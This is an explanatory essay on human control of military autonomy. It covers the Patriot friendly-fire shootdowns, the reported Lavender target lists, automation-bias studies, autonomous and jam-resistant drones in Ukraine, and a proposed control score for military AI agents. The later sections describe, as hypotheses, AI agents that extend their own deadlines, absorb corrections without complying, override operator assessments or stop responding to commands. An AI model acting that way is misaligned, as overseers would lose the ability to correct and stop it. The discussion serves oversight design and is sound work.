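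In the final mandate, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Russian objections over procedure had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the last session ran until nearly five on Saturday morning.

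The new mandate asks for an instrument and for recommendations on its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol. The earlier mandate asked only for elements of an instrument, so headlines that the talks collapsed overstate what happened. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument is "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the consensus rule still applies, so the governments that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can block the adoption of one in 2028.

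Supporters could then take the text to another forum, as supporters of a landmine ban did. Russia has said that discussing these weapons in another forum would be counterproductive, and it would probably not take part. A treaty without Russia or the United States could still affect them indirectly if their allies and suppliers joined. For example, an ally required to ensure that a person can deactivate its weapons might refuse to operate beside a munition that nobody can call back.

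## Human approval of machine proposals in the Patriot system and in Gaza

The UN experts' definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out software that only proposes targets for a person to approve. How much that person can prevent depends on what they know and how long they have to decide. In 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, and official inquiries reconstructed most of what happened. Much less is certain about the target lists that Israeli officers reportedly approved in Gaza.

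### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies an object and an operator must authorise the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded air, where software is more likely to misclassify something, so the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step,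 and crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley thinks the army trusted the automatic mode far too much after that war. He wrote a paper warning of the dangers in 1992, but it had no effect.

In the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot failed to intercept it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers had already written a fix but had not prioritized it, because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

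### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado aircraft were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the shooting down of the second aircraft by a Patriot crew. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen.

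A human was in the loop for this decision. According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode and the operator accepted the computer's identification. US Central Command concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

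The crew had very little information that could contradict the computer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen got no cockpit warning of it. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered so many of the world's missiles that a Tornado coming in to land met them.

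Their training also encouraged them to fire. The Ministry of Defence found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been a bad choice if the symbol had been correct.

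### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could keep tracking and classifying in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot.

On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley writes that there was no missile and electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired an interceptor. Its onboard seeker switched on near the predicted target, searched for a missile, and found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the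 pilot.

Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was the target. The operators grew "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

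According to Central Command, people chose to fire because they believed three agreeing reports, whereas Hawley holds that nobody chose to fire. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Central Command had access to the whole investigation, but Hawley studied the shootdowns for the army and explains how operators came to see a missile where there was an aircraft, which the published summary left out. The two accounts also differ on blame. An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the shot in flight, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if the army never acted on the recommendation.

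If Hawley is right, the standby order failed because the director took "ready" to be a step before a decision, when it was actually the software's last condition for firing. Anyone who relies on a switch like this needs to know what mode the rest of the system is in, and the director either didn't know or had forgotten.

The agreement between the batteries may have been very weak evidence. Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, called "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent evidence, because both radars had helped create the track they seemed to confirm. False tracks were a known problem. A television report quoted in the AI Incident Database describes Patriot operators during the invasion who saw spurious ballistic missiles on their screens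 and wondered whether the computer had generated them.

People can mislead each other this way without a computer. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in the same place. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

### Why an accurate system can raise mostly false alarms

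Suppose a radar records 10 tracks of enemy missiles and 10,000 of friendly aircraft. The software recognises every missile and mistakes 0.1 per cent of the friendly tracks for missiles. It therefore raises 10 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Half of its alarms are for friendly aircraft, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of friendly tracks correctly.

In general, if M is the number of missiles, d the share of them that the software detects, F the number of friendly tracks and f the false-alarm rate, then

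share of alarms that are friendly = (F × f) / (M × d + F × f).

The result depends heavily on the number of friendly aircraft per missile (the base rate). Only the traffic varies in the table, and the software stays the same.

| Traffic | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles, 10,000 friendly tracks | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 9 missiles, 41,000 friendly tracks | 9 | 41 | 82% |
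| 1,000 missiles, 10,000 friendly tracks | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The middle row uses real traffic figures from the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries fired at two friendly aircraft, far fewer than the forty-one in the row. That is one wrongful engagement for every 20,500 sorties, about a twentieth of the rate in the example, but it still means that two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

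One sortie can produce many tracks, because several radars may detect the same flight many times. The board estimated that 60 batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so the failure rate per observation was lower still. Nobody has published how many false alarms the crews saw and rightly ignored.

If the twenty alarms in the first row all look the same, an operator cannot do much by judgment alone. Approving them all would shoot down ten friendly aircraft, and refusing them all would let in ten missiles. The operator needs evidence that the computer hasn't already used. If a call to headquarters could identify nine of the ten friendly aircraft and never mistook a missile for one, eleven alarms would remain, only one of them a friendly aircraft. If headquarters were looking at the same radar data, the call might rule out none of the alarms, and the operator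 would feel surer of all twenty.

The last row shows the situation that engineers designed the automatic mode to handle. In a mass attack, an operator who questioned each alarm would nearly always be wrong, and the delay would let some missiles through. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy attacks would require a largely automatic protocol and operators who trusted it, but found that neither suited the airspace over Iraq. How far a crew should trust the system therefore depends partly on the surrounding traffic, and a crew trained for one war can trust it too much or too little in another.

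### Would more control have helped?

The board recommended more "operator involvement and control", with new software, displays and training to make it possible. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and a lasting fix for IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. He puts more weight on how the army bought the system. Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the software in a fixed sequence, with feedback from operators coming only at the end, when basic changes were too expensive. Testers had found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training.

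The British inquiry supports Ding on experience but not on control as a whole. A veteran crew would have lacked the same codes and had the same weak radio link. But according to the inquiry, a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without IFF. Giving operators more say over whether to fire makes sense if they also get the means to identify the target.

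A requirement for "positive human control" had already been in force for years. In Hawley's experience it had little effect, because developers and users considered it met if there was a "warm body" at the control station. He regards a highly automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automated in practice. A general had described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect people to stay alert in those conditions.

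The army accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, crews still moved on before they became really proficient, and similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons now requires readable displays and periodic reviews of training, but the Patriot crews' problem was not a lack of written requirements. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the inquiry into the USS Gettysburg's friendly-fire incident also found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

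As the quickest remedy in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly-fire incident much less likely, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. The rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though fortunately Iraq had no more missiles for it to stop.

### The Lavender lists

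Patriot crews took about a minute to judge a radar track, and Israeli intelligence officers reportedly took less time than that to decide whether to bomb a named person. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described Lavender, a program that used machine learning to score nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

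According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. An officer often spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. It then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a listed man entered his family home. For a junior militant, they said, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians.

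If the sample was typical, a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700, were there wrongly. The program reportedly confused militants with their relatives, with civil defence workers who had similar phone habits, and with people who had the same name. A short check of whether the target was male could have caught few of these errors. At twenty seconds per target, one officer could check the entire list in about five working weeks.

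Lavender also illustrates the base-rate problem. Gaza had about 2.3 million people before the war, so even with 3,700 wrong names, a tenth of its list, the program would have been more than 99.8 per cent accurate on residents who were not militants.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

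Later reporting has supported parts of the officers' account. The Guardian's similar story, published the same day, drew on the same six officers, so it isn't separate confirmation. A week later, the Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described software that started from known militants and ranked other people by how likely they were to be militants too. He said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021 and stressed that people made the decisions. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender gives each person a percentage score. The two later reports are hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the military uses AI to predict who is a militant.

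The same month, the New York Times reported an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In August 2025, the Guardian and +972 described an Israeli intelligence database with more than 47,000 named militants. Their report makes a list of 37,000 more believable, but it is also consistent with the military's use of the word "database" and does not show which names a program had proposed.

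The claims of twenty-second reviews and a 10 per cent error rate still rest on the officers' testimony. The military's reply doesn't really contradict the first claim, because a directive can require an independent examination and a tired officer with a long list can still spend only twenty seconds on it. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name would largely settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

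### Why the rules for autonomous weapons miss these systems

If the officers' account is right, Lavender chose the person, a second program chose the moment, and a human approved the strike. Lavender itself did not fire anything. The human approval is enough to keep such software out of the autonomous category under the Pentagon's directive and the UN experts' text. China's proposed ban would not cover it either, because a person intervenes.

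These texts make human action the dividing line because they were written mainly out of concern about weapons with nobody in the loop. An inspector can easily see whether a system waits for approval, but it is much harder to tell whether the person approving has thought about the decision. An army could take software that would need senior review inside a weapon, have it produce a list of names instead, and have an officer spend twenty seconds on each one. The error rate would hardly change, but the special rules for autonomous weapons would no longer apply.

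*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes to close this gap with extra oversight for any military system that depends on machine learning, carries its characteristic risks, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without a human overseer. Its list of deployed systems includes Lavender and the Pentagon's Project Maven. The drawback of this approach is its breadth. Software that merges intelligence reports also contributes to decisions on lethal force, and regulators with too many systems to review may examine none of them well.

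Under the law of war, the officer must verify a target no matter who or what proposed it. But that duty applies to each attack individually, and it may be very hard to reconstruct afterward what the officer looked at. Rules could require the software to record this.

### Experiments on automation bias

In a 1999 laboratory study of automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer that alerted them to problems. When the computer missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with only the gauges. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

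Michael Horowitz, who had earlier led the revision of the Pentagon's directive, and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger survey experiment, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was highest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. The survey was online, with no lives at stake. The researchers also did not assign people their knowledge of AI, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the pattern. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a short introductory course will make officers more careful.

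Professional expertise gives only partial protection against accepting a machine's mistakes. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent among the inexperienced and 46 per cent among the very experienced, even though they could see the mammograms themselves and were in no danger.

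Language models seem to have a similar effect. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73 per cent, while the group with sound advice scored 85 per cent, even though all 44 physicians had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output.

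None of these experiments tested a crew that believed a missile was about to hit them. Time pressure probably makes people rely more on the machine, though fear of killing a colleague might make some hesitate. The experiments do show that we cannot assume a trained person with the right to say no will usually spot a bad proposal.

### Remedies, and what they mean for civilian AI

The evidence for adding a second person, the obvious remedy, is poor. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the computer had missed, and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems. In another experiment that year, they found that people made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This supports naming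 a responsible officer, provided the officer answers for mistaken approvals and not only for the number of targets processed.

Another popular idea is to have the machine explain its recommendations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that force people to think, for example by making them commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, but that should matter less to an army than to a company that sells software.

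A good display can also prevent errors that alertness alone would not. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In one reconstruction that Ding describes, the ship's computer had changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew and given the old number to a US aircraft that was landing. When the crew asked about the old number, they got data on the wrong aircraft, and several of them reported that the airliner was descending. An alert about the new number might have helped more than additional training.

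Rare errors need a separate remedy. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback improved detection. Airport security services use a related method, inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. An army could put known errors into a target list during exercises and measure how many its reviewers catch.

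People who supervise civilian AI systems have the same problem, but each alarm is less likely to be correct. Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks in a series of actions, takes 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful. A monitor that catches the harmful action and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will produce about eleven alarms, ten of them false. After a few days of mostly false alarms, the supervisor will have learned to click "approve" without checking. Asking for approval more often would make this worse.

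A company could instead let the agent take easily reversible actions by itself and require approval only where a mistake would be serious. For those approvals, it could give the supervisor evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own description of its actions. It could also plant harmful requests and count how many the supervisor approves, as with the fake weapons. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on checking AI output and still followed bad advice. A regulator would learn more from the share of planted requests that supervisors catch than from proof that they attended training.

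## Drones that lose their radio link in Ukraine

A supervisor can correct a machine's mistake only if the correction reaches it. In Ukraine, corrections often don't get through because both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Manufacturers have responded with drones that can finish an attack without an operator, and some of the newer ones may also choose their own targets.

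The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the drone's frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an American think tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and arms makers, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones protect a tank or other valuable target out to 200 or 300 metres, where the pilot has to steer most precisely. Larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too, and a hill can block the signal without any jamming.

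### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Last-stage guidance takes over the flight after the operator has picked a target. CSIS describes the process for the VGI-9, a widely used module for FPV drones. The crew enters a PIN code to activate the targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use it. The pilot then flies towards the target area while the screen shows how strong the interference is. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the software steers the drone towards it. The drone no longer needs the radio link, though the pilot can still make slight corrections while the link lasts. The drone can lock on from outside a portable jammer's range and then fly through the jamming to the target.

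The Pentagon's directive would class this drone as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the individual target. If the link fails, that person has no control over the rest of the attack, which matters more the farther the drone flies alone. On the Ukrainian TFL-1 drone, a computer takes control for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At 100 km/h, that takes 18 seconds. CSIS describes another module, ZIR, that can operate alone for up to three kilometres. At the same speed, that takes nearly two minutes, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

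A drone can also lose its lock on a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### Use and hit rates

CSIS puts the success rate of drone strikes at about 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it, so one or two drones can replace eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with people who use or sell the drones, not from a controlled trial. A strike counts as successful if the drone hits within a "reasonable radius", which might mean some part of a tank rather than its weakest point. The gain is smaller for the best pilots, who already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without autonomous navigation.

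Other Ukrainians were less impressed. According to Stepanenko, one manufacturer said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Stepanenko concluded that neither army was yet using AI drones at scale. A pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it worked poorly on vehicles driving over rough ground.

Use has grown quickly since then. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former Ukrainian government adviser, told Breaking Defense (2025) that she thought the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. It is unclear how close Ukraine came. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range ones, which hit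 supply convoys far behind the front, to 2026. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, one of the longer-range models, in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). These 2026 accounts count drones, not hits, so they don't show whether the 70 to 80 per cent has held up.

### Drones that choose their own targets

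In the best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think no person picked the final target. The drone had a camera but no antenna, and none of the half-dozen drones flying with it transmitted anything. The drone's small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation on it, as well as code that they said showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. They believe an operator sets a destination, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks a target there, such as a propane tank.

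The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The evidence that it selected a target is its code, which was described by people on one side of the war. The computers that the reporters photographed came from two other wrecks. There is also some doubt about what went wrong. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building and missed its intended target. If so, the three people died because of a navigation error, which an operator with a working link might have corrected.

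Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. A Ukrainian drone developer has claimed that ten drones cut their own links in a test around mid-2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially fields no such systems.

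The Hornet is harder to classify, and its classification matters more than any test because Ukraine has used so many of them. A Janes analyst told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and let AI direct them on to military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). But UNITED24 Media, citing the German newspaper Bild, describes an operator who approves each target over a Starlink satellite link. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that some munitions can switch between human-authorised and AI-run modes, so both accounts may be accurate. It isn't publicly clear what a Hornet does if it loses the link before anyone has approved a target.

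### Limits set before launch

Once a drone loses its link, people control it only through the settings they chose before launch. A crew using ZIR can upload a mission to find and attack targets within a specified zone. The software recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery, so someone has to decide which of these it may attack. The limits the UN experts discussed include target type, area and duration. Because jamming can cut the link, someone also has to decide what the drone should do when that happens.

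| Behaviour on loss of link | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Finish an attack on a target the operator has locked | Nothing | The scene changes, or the lock slips |
| Hold course and height until the link returns | Some delay | The drone leaves the area that planners checked |
| Fly home | The attack fails | An armed drone comes back to its own side |
| Disarm and land | The attack fails, and the enemy may capture the drone | It may come down on someone |
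| Search for another target | Nothing | The software picks wrongly and nobody can intervene |

CSIS calls the VGI-9's cruise mode a "fail-safe" because it prevents a crash when the drone loses its signal. This protects the mission, but a drone that flies on may be more dangerous to people on the ground beyond the jammed area than one that comes down early. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a similar choice between returning home and flying on for drones that lose satellite navigation.

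A time limit can do a surprising amount. Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h, close to the Hornet's cruising speed of 99 km/h in StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026), and may turn in any direction after losing its link. If v is its speed and t the time it may keep flying, the area it could reach is

area = π × (v × t)².

The last column of the table assumes the camera can recognise objects up to 500 metres to either side, so the drone inspects a strip one kilometre wide.

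| Time without a link | Radius | Area within reach | Ground the drone inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 3.3 sq km |
| 10 minutes | 16.7 km | 873 sq km | 16.7 sq km |
| 2 hours | 200 km | 126,000 sq km | 200 sq km |

Cutting the time to a fifth, from ten minutes to two, cuts the area within reach to a twenty-fifth. This makes planning much easier, because planners have to look for civilians everywhere the drone might go. The number of objects it could mistake for a target falls less, to about a fifth, because the drone inspects only the strip along its path. In the last row, the area within reach is about a fifth the size of Ukraine, and nobody can check that much ground before a launch.

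Planners have to allow for wind when they work out the area the drone can reach. With a 30 km/h tailwind, the drone could fly 21.7 km in ten minutes, and a circle of that radius covers 69 per cent more area than the circle it could reach in still air. Planners also have to decide what restarts the ten-minute clock. If any signal does, a link that comes back for a second every nine minutes could keep the drone searching until its battery runs out. Restarting the clock only when an operator gives fresh permission would be safer.

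### Why a stop command is also a weakness

The enemy can block the radio command that stops a drone, or stop the drone by imitating the command or taking over the equipment that sends it.

Imitation is the easiest of these to prevent. If a drone obeyed any signal in the right format, the enemy could record a genuine stop command and play it back the next day. Engineers can have the drone accept only messages that include a number it has not seen before and proof that the sender has a secret key, so it rejects forgeries and recordings.

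This does not protect against an enemy who captures a control station with its keys, because the drone can't distinguish the enemy's commands from the operator's. Separate keys for each drone would limit the loss. So would a channel that can only stop drones, because an enemy with a captured station could then stop attacks but not turn the weapons on their owners. The VGI-9's PIN code prevents unauthorised people from starting an attack but doesn't help authorised people stop one.

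Encryption can't get a message through jamming, so the designer has to decide what the drone does when it loses contact. If it continues its mission, jamming removes the operator's ability to stop it. If it halts unless it receives fresh permission every two minutes, anyone with a jammer can stop it without learning any codes. Requiring fresh permission therefore gives the drone's own side more control, but also makes the drone easier for the enemy to stop.

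A reasonable compromise is for a drone that loses its link to stop searching for targets but continue an attack on a target that a person has already approved. The enemy could still disrupt searches by jamming the link, but not the last few seconds of an approved attack. The drone could also carry a receiver without a transmitter, so that it could receive a stop command without revealing its position. Its operator would then get no video from it and would have to learn from another source that the attack should stop.

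### The arguments about autonomy under jamming

The best argument for autonomy is that the operator has already lost control of a jammed drone. It crashes or drifts, and nobody chose what it hits. Last-stage guidance can steer the drone to the operator's chosen target more reliably than the operator could over a jammed link. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS describes replacing soldiers with machines as an existential necessity for Ukraine's armed forces.

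The risk of losing the radio link is a much stronger reason to let a drone finish an attack than to let it choose a target. Against a portable jammer, an operator can pick the target first and let the drone fly the last stretch alone. Against long-range jamming, the link may fail before the operator sees a target. A drone that can't choose one then has to turn back, so better jamming increases the pressure to let drones choose their own targets.

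The main argument against letting these drones select targets on their own is that they still make mistakes. Rob Lee, an American analyst of the war, says automatic target recognition produces a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a fault during a 200-kilometre flight without contact could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

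Small Wars Journal adds that such drones may leave no video or operator logs, which makes a crime harder to prove and easier to deny. Investigators recovered a good deal from the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, but they could read its computer only because it was unencrypted. CSIS recommends encryption to keep the enemy from copying software, but this would also keep investigators out.

Both armies have also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control and can't be jammed by radio noise. Stepanenko writes that these drones proved precise, simple and easy to produce in quantity while machine vision was still immature. The cable limits how far a drone can fly, so it would not work for a Hornet 200 kilometres away, but it weakens the claim that jamming makes autonomy necessary near the front.

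### Limits for civilian AI agents

Companies can put similar limits on civilian AI agents. Permissions can restrict an agent as the area and target list restrict a drone, and a time limit or default halt can stop it if nobody renews its task. A company has much less reason than an army to let its system continue after losing contact, because it can usually assume a stable connection to its own servers and a pause rarely leads to deaths. However, an agent that stops halfway through changing a database still needs a safe way to stop.

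An agent's connection can work perfectly while its supervisor is asleep, and an agent that takes five actions a second takes 3,000 in ten minutes. A company should therefore make the agent's permission expire unless a person has reviewed its work, whether or not the connection is up. A limit on the number of actions may be better than a time limit, because agents differ so much in speed.

An enemy with a jammer can block a drone's stop command from outside, but a capable AI agent working towards a goal might itself extend its own deadline if its permissions allowed that. The clock and the list of permissions should therefore be on a system that the agent can't change.

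## A proposed measure of control over military AI agents

Even with a working radio link, an AI agent such as a drone run by a language model may acknowledge a correction but carry out only part of it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways in which armed forces could lose control of such agents, and proposes a way to measure how much control the forces have at any moment.

Sahoo, an alignment researcher in Cambridge, objects that military policy treats control as something a system either has or lacks. An officer who knows that a drone has a human in the loop may still not know whether the drone responds properly after an hour of false sensor data. Sahoo instead proposes a control score between 0 and 1 that instruments update throughout the mission, with limits on the agents that tighten as the score falls.

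### Six failures and one score

Each failure comes from an ability that older military machines mostly lacked. For example, a drone that flies between fixed waypoints cannot misread an instruction written in English.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What Sahoo measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the operator did not intend | The average distance between intended and actual meaning |
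| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | The actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent relies on its own evidence over the operator's assessment | The largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small, authorised actions add up to something nobody can undo | A running total, in which each action costs between 0 and 1, set against a budget |
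| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | The time since the last confirmed checkpoint |
| Cascade severance | Agents in a group react defensively to one another and stop responding to people | The share of agents that answer commands and follow their last orders |

Sahoo converts each measurement to a scale on which 1 means full control and 0 means none. The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

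score = min(n1, n2, n3, n4, n5, n6).

Averaging the six measurements would hide failures. If five were at 1 and the correction measurement was at 0, the average would be 0.83, and the commander's screen would show normal operations even though the drones were ignoring every correction.

When the score is above 0.8, the mission continues as planned. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks on the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and between 0.2 and 0.4 they need explicit permission for every action. Below 0.2, they enter a safe state that planners chose beforehand, such as returning to base or powering down. Sahoo wants software outside the agent to impose these limits so that the agent can't plan around them, but specifies a hard block on the agent's tools only for scores below 0.4.

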